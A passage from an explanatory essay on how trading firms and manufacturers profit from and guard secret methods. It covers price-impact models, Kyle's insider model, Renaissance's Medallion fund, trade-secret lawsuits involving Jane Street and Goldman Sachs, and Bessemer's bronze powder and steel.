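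Putting *Q*\* into the profit formula gives 4*Va*³/(27*c*²*s*²), so profit rises with the cube of *a*. A forecast worth 0.2 per cent instead of 0.1 would justify an order four times as large and earn eight times as much, about $1,480. If rivals reduce the forecast's value to 0.05 per cent, the profit falls to $23. A slightly better forecaster therefore earns much more than its rivals from the same market.

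Cheaper trading matters almost as much. The profit depends on the inverse square of *c*, so cutting *c* by a tenth raises the profit by 23 per cent. This would help explain why, as BloombergQuint reports, the researchers Renaissance hired from IBM spent much of their time on execution costs and on how the firm's own trades moved prices. Rival firms described that as an especially hard problem.

A fund can get round the limit on each trade by making more trades, but only up to a point. One such trade a day in each of a thousand similar shares would use $556 million and earn about $46 million a year. If the firm doubled the value of its forecasts and halved *c*, the same thousand shares could absorb $8.9 billion and earn about $1.5 billion. So a fund's capacity can grow as its research improves or as markets get busier. Medallion's cap roughly doubled between 2005 and 2016, perhaps for both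 reasons.

### How reliable is the square-root law?

Researchers have found the square-root pattern in almost every market where they have looked for it. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) traces the evidence back to the early 1980s and to trading firms as well as universities. Earlier studies defined impact differently, pooled different assets and fitted the curve over different ranges, yet *Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets* (2011) found that the law held approximately in all of them. *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024), a survey of the whole Tokyo Stock Exchange, lists previous estimates of the exponent, which cluster around one half. The law also holds in Bitcoin, according to *Market Impact* (2022), even though Bitcoin trading differs from share trading in many ways.

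Researchers have not agreed on why price impact follows a square-root law, and *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025) describes the cause as an open question. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) built artificial metaorders by shuffling the trader identities attached to real orders in Tokyo, and these had the same impact as real metaorders. This suggests that the market responds mechanically to orders, regardless of motive. If so, a trader with a secret forecast moves the price about as much as a pension fund buying the same amount without one.

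The law works only for orders that are a small share of trading and take neither very little nor very much time to fill. *Order flow and price formation* (2021) reports that it fits metaorders above about 0.05 per cent of the market's volume, which made up roughly four fifths of one large database, and that impact is closer to linear for smaller ones. The $556,000 order in the example is about twice that threshold. The review also reports that a double-logarithmic curve fitted the data better than a square root in one extensive study. If impact is linear, there is still a best size, but the profit rises with the square of *a* instead of the cube.

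The constant *c* is the weakest part of the calculation. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, tested the law on Apple shares and found that a square root fitted much better than a straight line. Vasaikar estimated *c* at 0.69 before correcting for bias and 0.34 after. The study covers only one company's shares, and Vasaikar, an independent researcher, had to reconstruct the metaorders from an anonymous record of trades. In the example, the best order is $1.2 million if *c* is 0.69 and $4.8 million if it is 0.34.

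The example assumes that the trader pays the final price move on the whole order. A trader who buys gradually pays less on the early part, and about two thirds of the final move on average. Correcting this makes the best order 2.25 times as large. The example also ignores the cost of selling. If selling costs as much as buying, the best order shrinks to a quarter of its size. The formula therefore shows why capacity is limited and what the limit depends on, but nobody could use it to work out whether Medallion's limit should have been $5 billion or $20 billion.

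Once trading firms manage substantial sums, though, price impact becomes their dominant cost, according to *Agent-based models for latent liquidity and concave price impact* (2013).

### Why a trading edge is worth most to one user

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) gives the standard explanation of how an informed trader makes money when everyone knows that informed traders exist. In the model, an insider knows what a share will turn out to be worth, "noise traders" buy and sell for unrelated reasons, and market makers set the price and take the other side of the trades. The market makers see only the total of all orders, so they can't tell how much of it comes from the insider and how much from the noise traders.

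In the simplest version everyone trades once:

1. The share's value *v* has an average of *p*₀ and a standard deviation of σᵥ. The noise traders' total order averages zero and has a standard deviation of σᵤ.
2. The market makers raise the price by λ dollars for every share of net buying. The number λ is known as Kyle's lambda.
3. The insider takes this into account. If he orders *x* shares, he expects to make (*v* − *p*₀ − λ*x*)*x*, which is highest when *x* = (*v* − *p*₀)/2λ.
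4. Competition forces the market makers to set the price at their best estimate of the value, given the total order. They know how the insider will behave, and the only λ that fits is σᵥ/2σᵤ.

The insider's expected profit is then half the product of the two standard deviations, ½σᵥσᵤ.

Suppose a share is worth $100 on average, with a standard deviation of $2, and noise orders have a standard deviation of 100,000 shares. The market makers raise the price by one cent for every thousand shares. If the insider knows the share is worth $103, he buys 150,000 shares, which pushes the expected price to $101.50, and he expects to make $225,000. His profit averages $100,000 over everything he might learn.

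The informed trader limits his order even though he is certain of the asset's value and, in the model, doesn't mind risk. Cheng (2008), a Princeton teaching note on the model, points out that he would want to buy an unlimited amount if his buying didn't raise the price. When there are several rounds of trading, he spreads out his orders so that the price doesn't reveal his information too early.

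In Kyle's model, the insider's profit doubles if noise traders trade twice as much, so an edge's capacity depends on how much other people trade, not on how much money the insider has. Even a single round of trading reveals half of his information, in that it halves the uncertainty about the asset's value. As with the hazelnut trader, this leaks his forecast but not the method behind it.

Kyle assumed that the insider's order and the price are linear functions, which left open whether an insider could do better in some other equilibrium. *The one-period Kyle model has one equilibrium* (Monteiro and Tourky, 2026) proves that no other equilibrium exists. It also shows that no insider strategy can cost the noise traders more than ½σᵥσᵤ on average once the market makers price it correctly. The proof depends on values and noise orders being normally distributed.

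Now suppose that *N* traders all know the value. Holden and Subrahmanyam proved in 1992 that this version also has an equilibrium, as *Existence and convergence of discrete-time Kyle models with multiple insiders* (2026) notes. Each trader expects the others to push the price the same way, so he orders (*v* − *p*₀)/((*N* + 1)λ) shares. That is less than a sole insider would order at the same λ, but the orders add up to more. Repeating step 4 with these orders gives a combined profit of

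σᵥσᵤ · √*N*/(*N* + 1)

which equals ½σᵥσᵤ when *N* is 1 and falls as *N* rises.

Kyle's market makers adjust λ to the number of informed traders they expect. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) works out a simpler case in which *N* traders share an edge of *a* per unit and every unit traded moves the price by a fixed amount γ. Each trader earns *a*²/(γ(*N* + 1)²). Under the square-root law, the same reasoning gives a combined profit proportional to *N*²/(2*N* + 1)³. The last two columns of the table show the combined profit in these two cases as a percentage of a sole user's profit.

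| Traders with the edge | √*N*/(*N* + 1) | Combined profit (Kyle) | Profit each (Kyle) | Combined, linear impact | Combined, square-root impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | $100,000 | $100,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.471 | $94,300 | $47,100 | 89% | 86% |
| 10 | 0.287 | $57,500 | $5,750 | 33% | 29% |

Kyle's figures fall more slowly because his market makers expect ten informed traders to trade heavily, so they infer less from each share ordered and move the price less. In all three cases, the traders together order more than a sole user would, which moves the price far enough to reduce their combined profit.

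So selling a trading edge reduces its total value. In Kyle's model, a buyer who becomes the second user expects to make $47,100, so he would pay at most that. The seller keeps trading and also makes $47,100, which leaves him with at most $94,300 instead of the $100,000 he would make alone. If he sells to nine buyers, each paying everything they expect to earn, he ends up with $57,500. This loss comes on top of Arrow's disclosure problem, and it would remain even if the buyer trusted the seller completely and never told anyone else.

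The two users could in principle prevent the loss by signing a contract to trade no more in total than one would have traded, and share the full $100,000. But each would gain by secretly trading a little more, and since trading is anonymous, neither could easily catch the other. The argument is also weaker for a seller who can't use the edge fully himself. Kyle's insider has all the money he needs and no fear of risk. A small firm that lacks capital or can't afford a bad year may earn more by selling the edge than by trading on it, as the hazelnut trader would have done. Medallion had cheap borrowing and a very steady record, so neither exception applied.

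The same arithmetic applies when a rival finds the edge independently, except that the rival pays nothing for it.

### The funds that outsiders could buy

In the summer of 2005, shortly before the last outside investors left Medallion, Renaissance launched a separate fund for outsiders. The Renaissance Institutional Equities Fund buys American shares and holds them for months or longer. Simons said at the time that it could theoretically manage as much as $100 billion. It had $25.6 billion by September 2007, according to Teitelbaum, after Simons had limited new investments to $1.5 billion a month. He claimed that another fund for outsiders, which traded commodities, could manage $50 billion.

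The theory explains why a slower fund should be able to place larger orders. A share's typical price move grows with the square root of the period measured. If a firm can forecast the same fraction of the move over any period, *a* also grows with the square root of the holding time, so the best order, which depends on *a*², grows in proportion to the holding time. A fund that holds shares for six months could place orders 18 times as large as one that holds them for seven trading days. Each trade would gain about four times as much per dollar, but the fund would make only one eighteenth as many trades, so its annual return would be about a quarter as high.

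In practice the slow fund probably does worse than this, because forecasting works less well over longer periods. According to The Economist, market inefficiencies are larger over short periods, and an algorithm is more likely to be right about them. On this view, Renaissance kept the short-term edge for itself, which had little room for outsiders' money, and charged outsiders fees to invest in the longer-term one, which had plenty of room.

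Medallion reportedly gained 76 per cent in 2020. By 25 December that year, Renaissance's Institutional Equities Fund had lost about 23 per cent and its Diversified Alpha fund about 34 per cent, according to Institutional Investor.

The outside funds have since recovered unevenly. Taub (2025) reported in *Renaissance's Public Funds Stage Double-Digit Comeback in November* that both gained more than 12 per cent that month after a bad October, which left the Institutional Equities Fund up only slightly for the year. That fund lost money over the first half of 2026 but gained 9.2 per cent in July, according to News Anyway. Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses* gives the results to the end of October.

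| Period | Medallion | Institutional Equities | Diversified Alpha | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | +82.4% | −16% | not yet launched | Institutional Investor |
| 2020 | +76% | −22.6% | −33.6% | Institutional Investor |
| 2025 to November | no figure | +2.3% | no figure | Taub |
| 2026 to October | no figure | +12.3% | +22.4% | Hedgeweek |

The Institutional Equities Fund returned 8.05 per cent a year from its launch to the end of 2020, while the S&P 500 returned 9.6 per cent. WhaleWisdom's *Renaissance Technologies LLC*, a profile on a financial data site, gives the fund's target as a higher risk-adjusted return than the S&P 500 with a beta of 0.4 or less, meaning that the fund should move less than half as much as the market.

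The two funds differ in more than size, so these results can't prove that too much money ruins a trading edge. A Medallion investor told Institutional Investor that the Institutional Equities Fund holds its positions for six months to a year, and that the two funds share only their software and senior managers. Medallion also uses more leverage. When the pandemic disrupted the historical patterns behind the models in 2020, Medallion could adjust quickly, while the slower fund still held positions it had chosen for earlier conditions.

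Most of the losses in 2020 must have come from bad forecasts, because price impact could not have caused losses that large. Even if every purchase and sale were as large as a whole day's trading in the share, each would cost about 2 per cent by the formula. A fund that replaces its holdings once or twice a year would therefore lose 4 to 8 per cent a year to impact.

In August 2007 Simons wrote to investors in the Institutional Equities Fund, one of Renaissance's outside funds, that some of its predictive signals were "undoubtedly shared by a number of long/short hedge funds". Teitelbaum found that Renaissance and its rival AQR had four of their ten largest shareholdings in common that June. The overlap alone is weak evidence, since the four were big companies such as IBM and Chevron that many funds would hold. Together with the letter, though, it suggests that many firms were already using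 this fund's edge. In the models above, that alone would make the edge much less profitable than Medallion's.

Medallion's capital roughly doubled from 2005 to 2016 and its returns stayed very high, so $10 billion was clearly not too much for it. That growth is the closest thing to a fair test of the cap, which would compare the fund with a larger version of itself. Renaissance has never let Medallion grow enough for outsiders to see how it would have performed with $20 billion.

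## How did trading firms guard their methods, and how did the methods leak?

Reserving Medallion for the staff also helped Renaissance keep its method secret. Outsiders can see at most a firm's orders, so a trading method leaks mainly through people who change jobs, and giving up a place in Medallion is expensive.

### Hiring people who are unlikely to leave

In the mid-1990s Renaissance rejected anyone with Wall Street experience or even a background in finance, according to BloombergQuint. It hired scientists instead, including several of Mercer and Brown's former colleagues at IBM. Simons wanted them for their research ability, but the policy also suited a secretive firm. A mathematician who has never worked in finance has few contacts at other funds. If he leaves, he will probably go back to a university, where he has little use for a trading method. Most people who left Renaissance did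 go into academia or philanthropy.

The firm made a few exceptions. In 2001 it hired Alexander Belopolsky, who had recently worked on Wall Street and had changed jobs often. Nick Patterson, a researcher at the firm, opposed the hire for that reason, and two years later Belopolsky left for a rival. But Alexey Kononenko, who had also worked briefly on Wall Street, stayed and rose to a larger role in the share-trading group. Two cases are too few to tell whether the rule protected the firm's secrets or only excluded good people.

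### Making it expensive to leave

Renaissance puts a quarter of each employee's pay into Medallion and holds it there for four years. It also lets employees buy a further allocation, which depends on their contribution to the firm as a whole.

An employee with $5 million in Medallion would make $1.95 million a year at the fund's average return of 39 per cent after fees. In a fund that returns 10 per cent he would make $500,000, so losing his job and his place in the fund would cost him $1.45 million a year on top of his salary. Former employees could also invest after 2006, which gave the firm some leverage over people who had already left, since it would presumably not extend the offer to anyone working for a competitor.

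A rival can still outbid the firm. In the example of Kyle's model, a secret earned $100,000 for one user and $47,100 each for two, so a rival could offer up to $47,100 to anyone who brought it the whole secret. If three employees knew it, the firm would have to pay them $141,300 in total to match the highest offer, more than the secret earns. Pay alone can therefore retain only a few people who know the whole secret.

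A researcher who left the firm could take Medallion's main ideas, but he would have to rebuild the code and data. The code runs to several million lines, partly in a programming language that the firm's scientists invented, and it depends on data they spent years collecting and cleaning.

### Contracts and paid leave

Almost every trading firm asks its staff to sign a confidentiality (or non-disclosure) agreement. Jane Street, an American firm that trades with its own money, sued two former traders and their new employer in 2024. According to its *Amended Complaint* (2024), its agreement bars traders from using or disclosing the firm's confidential information anywhere else, even after they leave, and this includes information they remember. The agreement also gives the firm ownership of anything they develop that relates to trading.

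The agreement doesn't cover a trader's "general skills, knowledge and experience". Without that exception he could never work in the industry again, but it leaves a lot of room for dispute. Someone who has spent five years learning which option prices tend to be wrong has acquired both a skill and a secret, and he may not be able to separate them.

A non-compete agreement bars a departing employee from working for a competitor for a fixed period, so the firm only has to show where he works, not which methods he is using. Jane Street doesn't usually ask for one and attributes this to its open and collaborative culture. Non-competes can also put off good recruits, and some American states don't enforce them.

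Under paid leave, often called garden leave, a firm keeps paying a departing employee for some months on condition that he doesn't start work for a rival. He still remembers the method, but by the time he can use it, markets may have changed, and the firm has had longer to profit from the method before he could take it to a rival.

Jane Street's case gives an idea of what such a delay can be worth. Douglas Schadewald, one of the two traders, gave notice on 5 February 2024, and the firm believed he was using its strategy at his new job by early March. The strategy had reportedly earned $1 billion in 2023. At that rate, six months of leave would have protected about $500 million, if nobody else found the strategy in the meantime. The firm could have asked for this leave when Schadewald signed a revised confidentiality agreement in December 2023, six weeks before he resigned, when the strategy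 was at its most profitable.

### Who inside the firm may know

Renaissance is unusually open with its own researchers. Teams specialise, but anyone can work on anything, and the staff meet every Tuesday to discuss ideas. Simons told an audience at MIT in 2010 that the firm makes sure everyone knows what everyone else is doing, because "that's what stimulates people".

Medallion's design also makes openness among researchers useful. All its strategies run together as one system, and a new signal adds profit only if the system doesn't already contain it in some other form. A researcher who couldn't see the rest of the system couldn't check whether it did.

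Other firms separate their teams. The Fashion Law's *The $1B Jane Street Clash Shows the High Stakes of Intangible Assets* (2025) describes how Millennium Management, a large American hedge fund firm, runs its traders in groups known as pods. A trader who leaves can take only his own pod's methods with him. Separation also suits firms that pay managers out of their own team's profits, since those managers have little reason to share their best ideas with colleagues. The drawback is that two pods may pay to discover the same thing, and nobody combines their weaker signals into a stronger forecast.

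At Renaissance, one researcher's discovery raises the return on everyone's stake in Medallion, so the discoverer loses nothing by sharing it. But because researchers share their work, many of them know enough to be worth poaching, so the firm needs the four-year deferral more than a firm with separate teams would.

Jane Street encourages collaboration but restricts access to sensitive data and algorithms with passwords, encryption and security badges. The team working on the disputed strategy still grew from five people to about twenty-five. The complaint quotes Schadewald warning that the team must not talk to "brokers or friends" about it. He also suggested leaving the strategy's profits out of the firm's internal accounts, because such a large figure might make colleagues curious. Access rules couldn't stop Schadewald from taking the strategy to a rival, because he had helped develop it.

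### Renaissance against Millennium

Belopolsky left Renaissance for Millennium in 2003 with a colleague, Pavel Volfbeyn. Millennium had offered them good bonuses and a large share of the profits they made, which Renaissance's shared fund didn't give them. Renaissance sued both men and Millennium.

Renaissance Technologies alleged that two men had used its secret statistical algorithms to build an automated share-trading system for their employer, Millennium, according to *Renaissance Technologies Corp. Settles Trade Secrets Dispute* (2009), an account by Cravath, the law firm that represented Renaissance. Millennium settled for $20 million in 2007 and fired both men. The men settled separately with Renaissance in 2008, on confidential terms.

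Neither side published what the system had earned, and the $20 million settlement is a poor guide to it. Medallion had roughly $5 billion at the time and gained 86 per cent in 2007, so the settlement equalled about one average trading day's profit. Reaching it also took four years, which is longer than many trading edges last. Whatever the two men took, it did no visible harm to Medallion, which averaged more than 40 per cent a year after fees from about the time they left until 2016. Medallion might have earned more if a competitor had not been using some of its methods, but nobody outside the two firms can check.

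### Goldman Sachs and its programmer

Sergey Aleynikov helped write the software that Goldman Sachs used for high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. In 2009 Teza Technologies, a start-up, hired him to build such a system from scratch. He encrypted and uploaded more than 500,000 lines of Goldman's code, according to Cooley's *Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit Narrows Scope of Federal Laws*. Someone could use the code to create new trading software, according to Willkie's *Another Decision in Goldman Code Theft Case* (2018), which gives no figure for what the code earned.

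A federal jury convicted Aleynikov in 2010 under a stolen-property law and an economic espionage law. The judge sentenced him to 97 months in prison, according to Midpage's case summary, *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012). An appeals court reversed both convictions in 2012. According to Justia's *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012), the court held that the code he uploaded was not a stolen "good" under the first law. The second law covered only secrets related to a product "produced for or placed in" interstate or foreign commerce, and the court held that Goldman's trading system was not such a product.

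So Goldman had less protection under federal criminal law because it kept the system for its own use. The espionage charge would have been stronger if Goldman had sold the software to other banks. Lawyers at Cooley thought the ruling would probably also apply to companies that sell a service running on their software without handing over the software. Congress soon changed the law to cover products and services that a firm uses in commerce, as well as those it sells.

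The method of copying also affected how easily theft could be proved. Samarth Agrawal, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, printed thousands of pages of its trading code to take to his next employer. Police arrested him on the day he was due to start there. Crowell & Moring's *Second Circuit Affirms Conviction for Theft of Computer Code* reports that the same appeals court upheld his conviction, unanimously on the stolen-property charge and by a split vote on the espionage charge. The stolen-property charge was much easier to prove because the printed pages were physical objects.

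New York prosecutors then charged Aleynikov under a state law against making a "tangible reproduction" of secret scientific material. The jury convicted him, but in 2015 the trial judge threw out the verdict because he did not think code on a server was tangible. A higher court reinstated it. In May 2018 the state's highest court, the New York Court of Appeals, upheld the conviction in *People v. Aleynikov* because he had made a physical copy of the code on the server's hard drive. By then almost nine years had passed since he uploaded the code, so it can't have been much use to a high-frequency trader.

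### Jane Street's secret trade

In April 2024 Jane Street sued Schadewald, his colleague Daniel Spottiswood and Millennium, the first time in its 24 years that it had sued a former employee. It said the two traders had taken a strategy it had been developing since 2018. The early findings were so odd that many people at the firm didn't believe them. In 2023 it placed a series of expensive trades just to see how the market responded, and used what it learned to build forecasting models. Profits then rose several times over.

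The firm blacked out the name of the market in its court papers, but the secret lasted only a few days. On 22 April, the financial columnist Matt Levine published *The Secret Trade Was Options in India* (2024). A court hearing also revealed that the strategy had made $1 billion in 2023, according to Hedgeweek's *Jane Street and Millennium Settle Dispute Over Alleged Trading Strategy Theft*. A rival who knew both facts would have a good idea of which market to research, even without knowing how the strategy worked.

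Jane Street claimed that the two traders had cost it more than $150 million in February and March. Schadewald replied that this was impossible because they had made only about $4 million for Millennium by mid-April, as Bloomberg's *Ex-Jane Street Trader Pillories Claims He Stole Trade Secrets* (2024) reported. In Kyle's model, a second user who trades sensibly costs the first only slightly more than he earns himself, so a $4 million gain would have cost Jane Street perhaps $5 million. A newcomer who traded far too heavily could do much more damage while earning little, and Jane Street did see orders that mirrored its own. Still, the gap between the claimed loss and the reported gain suggests that something else contributed to the fall in Jane Street's profits, unless one of the figures is wrong.

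The traders said they left because they were disappointed with their 2023 pay. They called Jane Street's description of the strategy so vague that it "could apply to almost any trading in options on exchanges in India", according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). Millennium pointed out that it had been trading in India for years.

The judge, Paul Engelmayer, refused to stop the traders from using the strategy while the case went on. In May he said he didn't think Jane Street had identified a trade secret it could sue over, and ordered it to describe the strategy in more detail. He then ruled that it had to show this description to Schadewald and Spottiswood. Jane Street objected that this would give them a "roadmap" for further theft, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Jane Street Gets Millennium Trade Secrets Countersuit Dismissed* (2024).

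Anyone who sues over a secret method must describe it precisely enough for the court to protect it, and that description goes to the people accused of stealing it. Jane Street and Millennium settled their case in December 2024 without disclosing the terms. The case had raised the question of whether a trading strategy can be a trade secret at all (Claims Journal, 2024), and the settlement left it unanswered.

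### The Indian regulator's order

On 3 July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's market regulator, temporarily banned Jane Street from trading there. It accused the firm of manipulating Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares, on days when options on the index expired. SEBI's account of the trades, as Tiwari (2025) reported in *Sebi refuses more data to US trading firm Jane Street*, goes roughly like this:

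1. Jane Street bought bank shares and futures, which pushed up the index.
2. Meanwhile it built up a much larger position in index options that would gain if the index fell.
3. It sold the shares and futures, and the index fell back.
4. It lost money on the shares and futures, but made more on the options.

SEBI's figures for January 2023 to March 2025, reported in The New Indian Express' *SAT postpones Jane Street hearing to Feb '25* (2026), fit that pattern. Jane Street made 444 billion rupees on index options and lost 77 billion on shares and futures, for a net profit of 367 billion rupees, or about $4.3 billion. SEBI regards only 48 billion rupees of this, about $567 million, as unlawful gains.

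Jane Street denies manipulation and calls its trades ordinary index arbitrage. When options imply a higher value for an index than its shares do, an arbitrageur buys the shares and uses options to bet against the index. His orders can look much like a manipulator's, and either trader may lose on one side and gain on the other. They differ in why they trade and whether they deliberately trade enough to move the index. To prove his innocence, the arbitrageur may have to explain how he decides what to trade, which is what he most wants to keep secret.

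SEBI's lawyer told the Securities Appellate Tribunal in October 2026 that Jane Street had to explain its strategies, and that if it did so convincingly the order would "probably be vacated", according to Tiwari's *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing*. Jane Street first wants to see more of SEBI's evidence, particularly the records of two reviews from late 2024, one by India's National Stock Exchange and one by SEBI's own surveillance department. Both reportedly found no proof of manipulation and recommended no further action, according to Mint's *SAT to pass order in Jane Street ‘manipulation’ case on 21 October*.

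The firm deposited the $567 million within days of the order, and SEBI lifted the ban on 18 July 2025. Two months later Jane Street had still not resumed trading in India, according to Republic World's *Securities Appellate Tribunal Directs SEBI to Justify Denial of Documents* (2025). The tribunal was due to rule on the documents on 21 October 2026 but reserved its order again that day (Tiwari, *Jane Street appeal*, 2026). More than fifteen months after the ban, SEBI was still investigating and nobody had ruled on whether Jane Street manipulated the market.

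The Fashion Law says the lawsuit drew SEBI's attention to Jane Street. That is plausible, since the lawsuit made the firm's Indian profits widely known, but there may have been other causes. Jane Street points to a complaint from a hedge fund manager in the United Arab Emirates, which it says reversed the direction of SEBI's case within twenty days of the favourable reviews. SEBI's allegations may not concern the same strategy as the lawsuit.

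### August 2007: rivals with the same positions

A trading firm can lose much of its edge without any theft, because others find the same patterns in the same public data. The best evidence comes from the week of 6 August 2007, when many quantitative share-trading funds lost money together. The worst losses began on Tuesday and Wednesday, while the general market was fairly calm. Before prices partly recovered on Friday, some of the industry's steadiest funds were down 5 to 30 per cent for the month.

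The funds wouldn't disclose what they held, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, tested a simple strategy that anybody could have read about since 1990. Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better, expecting both to return towards the average. With *N* shares, the weight of share *i* in the portfolio is

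−(1/*N*) × (yesterday's return on share *i* − yesterday's average return)

If three shares returned 3 per cent, zero and minus 3 per cent, their average return is zero. The strategy's weights are then −1, 0 and +1 per cent. It shorts the first share and buys the same amount of the third, so general market moves should largely cancel out, as they do for Medallion.

This public strategy also lost heavily in the same week. Khandani and Lo proposed that one or more large funds had sold their portfolios quickly, perhaps to raise cash to cover losses on mortgage investments. Their selling pushed down the prices of shares they owned, and buying back their short positions pushed up the prices of shares they had bet against. Any fund with similar positions lost on both. Some of these funds then cut their own positions to limit their losses, which moved prices further. The rebound on Friday supports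 this explanation, because prices should recover once forced selling stops. A forecasting method that had stopped working would not have recovered its losses so quickly.

The test strategy's expected return fell steadily for years as competitors put more money into this kind of trading. Funds borrowed more to make up for the lower returns, which probably made their losses in August larger.

Khandani and Lo called their conclusions tentative and warned that they might be "far off the mark", because they had no data from the funds. Their follow-up (Khandani and Lo, 2011) used transaction data to date the main selling more precisely, to the morning of 6 August, with a smaller burst on 1 August. They also found signs that market makers had temporarily withdrawn money from 8 August, which would have worsened the losses. Funds can hold the same shares without using the same method, so the losses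 show that the funds' positions overlapped but only make it likely that some of their signals did too.

Medallion also lost almost $1 billion in a few days, and its managers were about to start selling when the market turned. Selling would have locked in the losses and probably added to everyone else's. Simons's letter about shared signals concerned only the institutional fund, but Medallion's losses suggest that other investors held some of the staff fund's positions too. The danger of a catastrophic loss was clearly real, and Renaissance later cited it to the Senate as one reason for its barrier options.

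### Recruiting scientists who can't talk about their work

Secrecy also makes it harder to hire the people who find new edges. Speaking to Bloomberg in 2026, Charles Martinez, who runs academic outreach for the London trading firm G-Research, imagined one of the firm's researchers meeting a friend from OpenAI. The friend could describe what he had built, but the researcher could only reply, "Yeah, I did something, but I can't tell you." The Business Times published Bloomberg's report as *Quant firms are racing to fund PhDs, build labs*.

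Trading firms partly make up for this with money. New PhDs in machine learning and related fields typically earn $450,000 to $650,000 in their first year, and a few get as much as $800,000. But AI labs pay well too, and can also offer public recognition and shares in a fast-growing company. Alex Davies, chief technology officer of the trading firm Jump, calls them "clearly the biggest competitor right now". He thinks markets still appeal to people who like hard problems, because a market changes as soon as someone trades on a good forecast, whereas a language doesn't get harder to translate once a machine has learned it.

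Several quantitative trading firms now pay for research they don't keep secret. G-Research funds 43 PhD students at British universities and 36 researchers in a European machine-learning network, and doesn't expect them to join the firm or work on anything useful to finance. Qube Research & Technologies sponsors more than 70 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers. Capital Fund Management in Paris has built a lab whose scientists publish, attend conferences and are under no pressure to produce trading models. The firm hopes they will bring back ideas from universities. They can talk freely without giving much away because they don't build the firm's models.

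Nearly half of the top-tier sponsors of the December 2026 NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, are financial firms. Even so, Hudson River Trading has lost several employees to OpenAI, and researchers from the hedge fund Two Sigma have gone to Anthropic. Bloomberg found that moves in the other direction are less common, though a few scientists have left Google DeepMind for Jump and Citadel Securities.

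## How have manufacturers lived off secret processes?

A manufacturer with a secret process can sell its product to anyone, including its rivals, and reveal much less than a trading firm does with each order, because a finished product often carries little trace of how it was made. Chemical analysis of white paint can identify the pigment, but it won't show how hot the furnace was or which faults took the maker ten years to fix.

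### Bessemer's bronze powder

In about 1840 the English engineer Henry Bessemer bought some gold-coloured powder to letter a portfolio. Bessemer wrote in his autobiography that the price, seven shillings an ounce, surprised him. A test with acid showed that the powder contained no gold. It was brass, and the raw material cost perhaps sixpence a pound. Craftsmen in Nuremberg made the powder by beating the metal into thin leaf and grinding it by hand, and they kept their methods secret.

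Bessemer built a machine to cut powder from solid brass, but the result was dull. A year later he compared his powder with the German powder under a microscope. The German particles were flat flakes that lay together and reflected light like a polished sheet, while his were curled grains. He had learned from the product what a good particle looks like, but he still had to invent a way to make such particles by steam power.

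He decided against a patent because he could not have enforced it. Anyone could buy the printed description for sixpence, build the machines abroad and smuggle the powder into Britain, and nobody could tell from a powder which machine had made it. His safeguards were elaborate:

- He split the drawings between engineering works in Manchester, Glasgow, Liverpool and London, so that no engineer could guess what the parts were for.
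- He designed the machines to run and stop by themselves, so that his wife's three brothers, on high salaries, could do the work of seventy or eighty men.
- The factory had a single outside door, and skylights instead of windows in all but the entrance room. Each machine stood in a locked room inside its own case.

For probably twenty years, only five people entered Bessemer's factory. When a visitor from Bavaria tried to buy the design of the machines, Bessemer posed as the engineer who had built them and described a method that could not work.

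The first order sold at 80 shillings a pound. Bessemer had contracted to cover salaries, materials, rent and power for 5s. 6d. a pound, which left 74s. 6d., a margin of 93 per cent, to share with the partner who had put up the capital. After a 25 per cent discount to dealers, the margin would have been about 91 per cent. Bessemer says that at ordinary wages the powder would have cost no more than a thirtieth of its price, or about 2s. 8d. a pound. Secrecy may therefore have doubled his costs, mainly through the brothers' salaries, but at these prices that made little difference to the profit.

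He doesn't give a total profit, but the powder kept his family in comfort and helped pay for 110 patents on other inventions, without outside investors. He says in different places that the secret lasted about 35 years, more than 30 and more than 40, and he doesn't explain how it ended. By the time he wrote, the powder sold for 2s. 3d. to 2s. 9d. a pound, so competition had brought the price down to roughly what it would have cost him to make at ordinary wages.

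### Why Bessemer patented his steel process

Bessemer instead patented his most famous invention, a way of turning molten pig iron into steel by blowing air through it. He described it in a public lecture in August 1856, and *The Times* printed the lecture. A chemist at the Dowlais ironworks in Wales read the article, built a furnace in a shed and tried the process successfully. Within two weeks of publication, the works' trustees were in London asking for a licence.

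The early licences were cheap because Bessemer wanted one big ironmaster in each district to have a reason to defend the patents. A buyer paid one year's royalty, at ten shillings a ton, and after that only a farthing a ton for the life of the patents. Bessemer sold £27,000 of licences in less than a month, and turned down £50,000 for all his British rights.

Then the licensees' trials failed, because most British pig iron contained phosphorus and the process did not remove it. Bessemer complains that none of them helped him. It took him about two years to show that the process worked with purer iron, and by then nobody in the trade believed him. He later bought the licences back for £32,500.

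So Bessemer used the process himself to advertise it. With four partners he opened a steelworks in Sheffield that undercut other makers by £10 to £15 a ton, and he let prospective licensees inspect it. Over fourteen years the partners received 57 times their capital in profits, and they then sold the works for another 24 times that capital. Licensees also came back. Bessemer recalled receiving £50,000 to £60,000 in royalties from one of them, the Ebbw Vale Company, and Wikipedia's *Henry Bessemer* puts his total royalties at well over £1 million.

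Bessemer's steel royalties didn't last as long as his powder secret. He first asked steelmakers for £2 a ton, but by May 1869 he was accepting 2s. 6d., according to the Science Museum Group's *Licence agreement between Henry Bessemer and Robert Longsdon on the one hand*. The popular history *All About Inventions and Discoveries* dates the end of the patents to 1870. Even so, steel made him far richer than the powder did. Three relatives in a locked building could supply the world with bronze powder, but steel output eventually passed 10 million tons a year, more than any single firm could have made. He also could not have hidden the process from thousands of furnace workers. Once the steel royalties were coming in, he gave the powder works to the brother-in-law who still ran it.

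### The Chamberlens' forceps

The Chamberlens, a family of French Protestant refugees who practised in London, began using obstetric forceps in about 1600. The operator slides two curved blades separately around the baby's head, then joins them and pulls. Without forceps, a surgeon called to a blocked birth could often save the mother only by killing the child.

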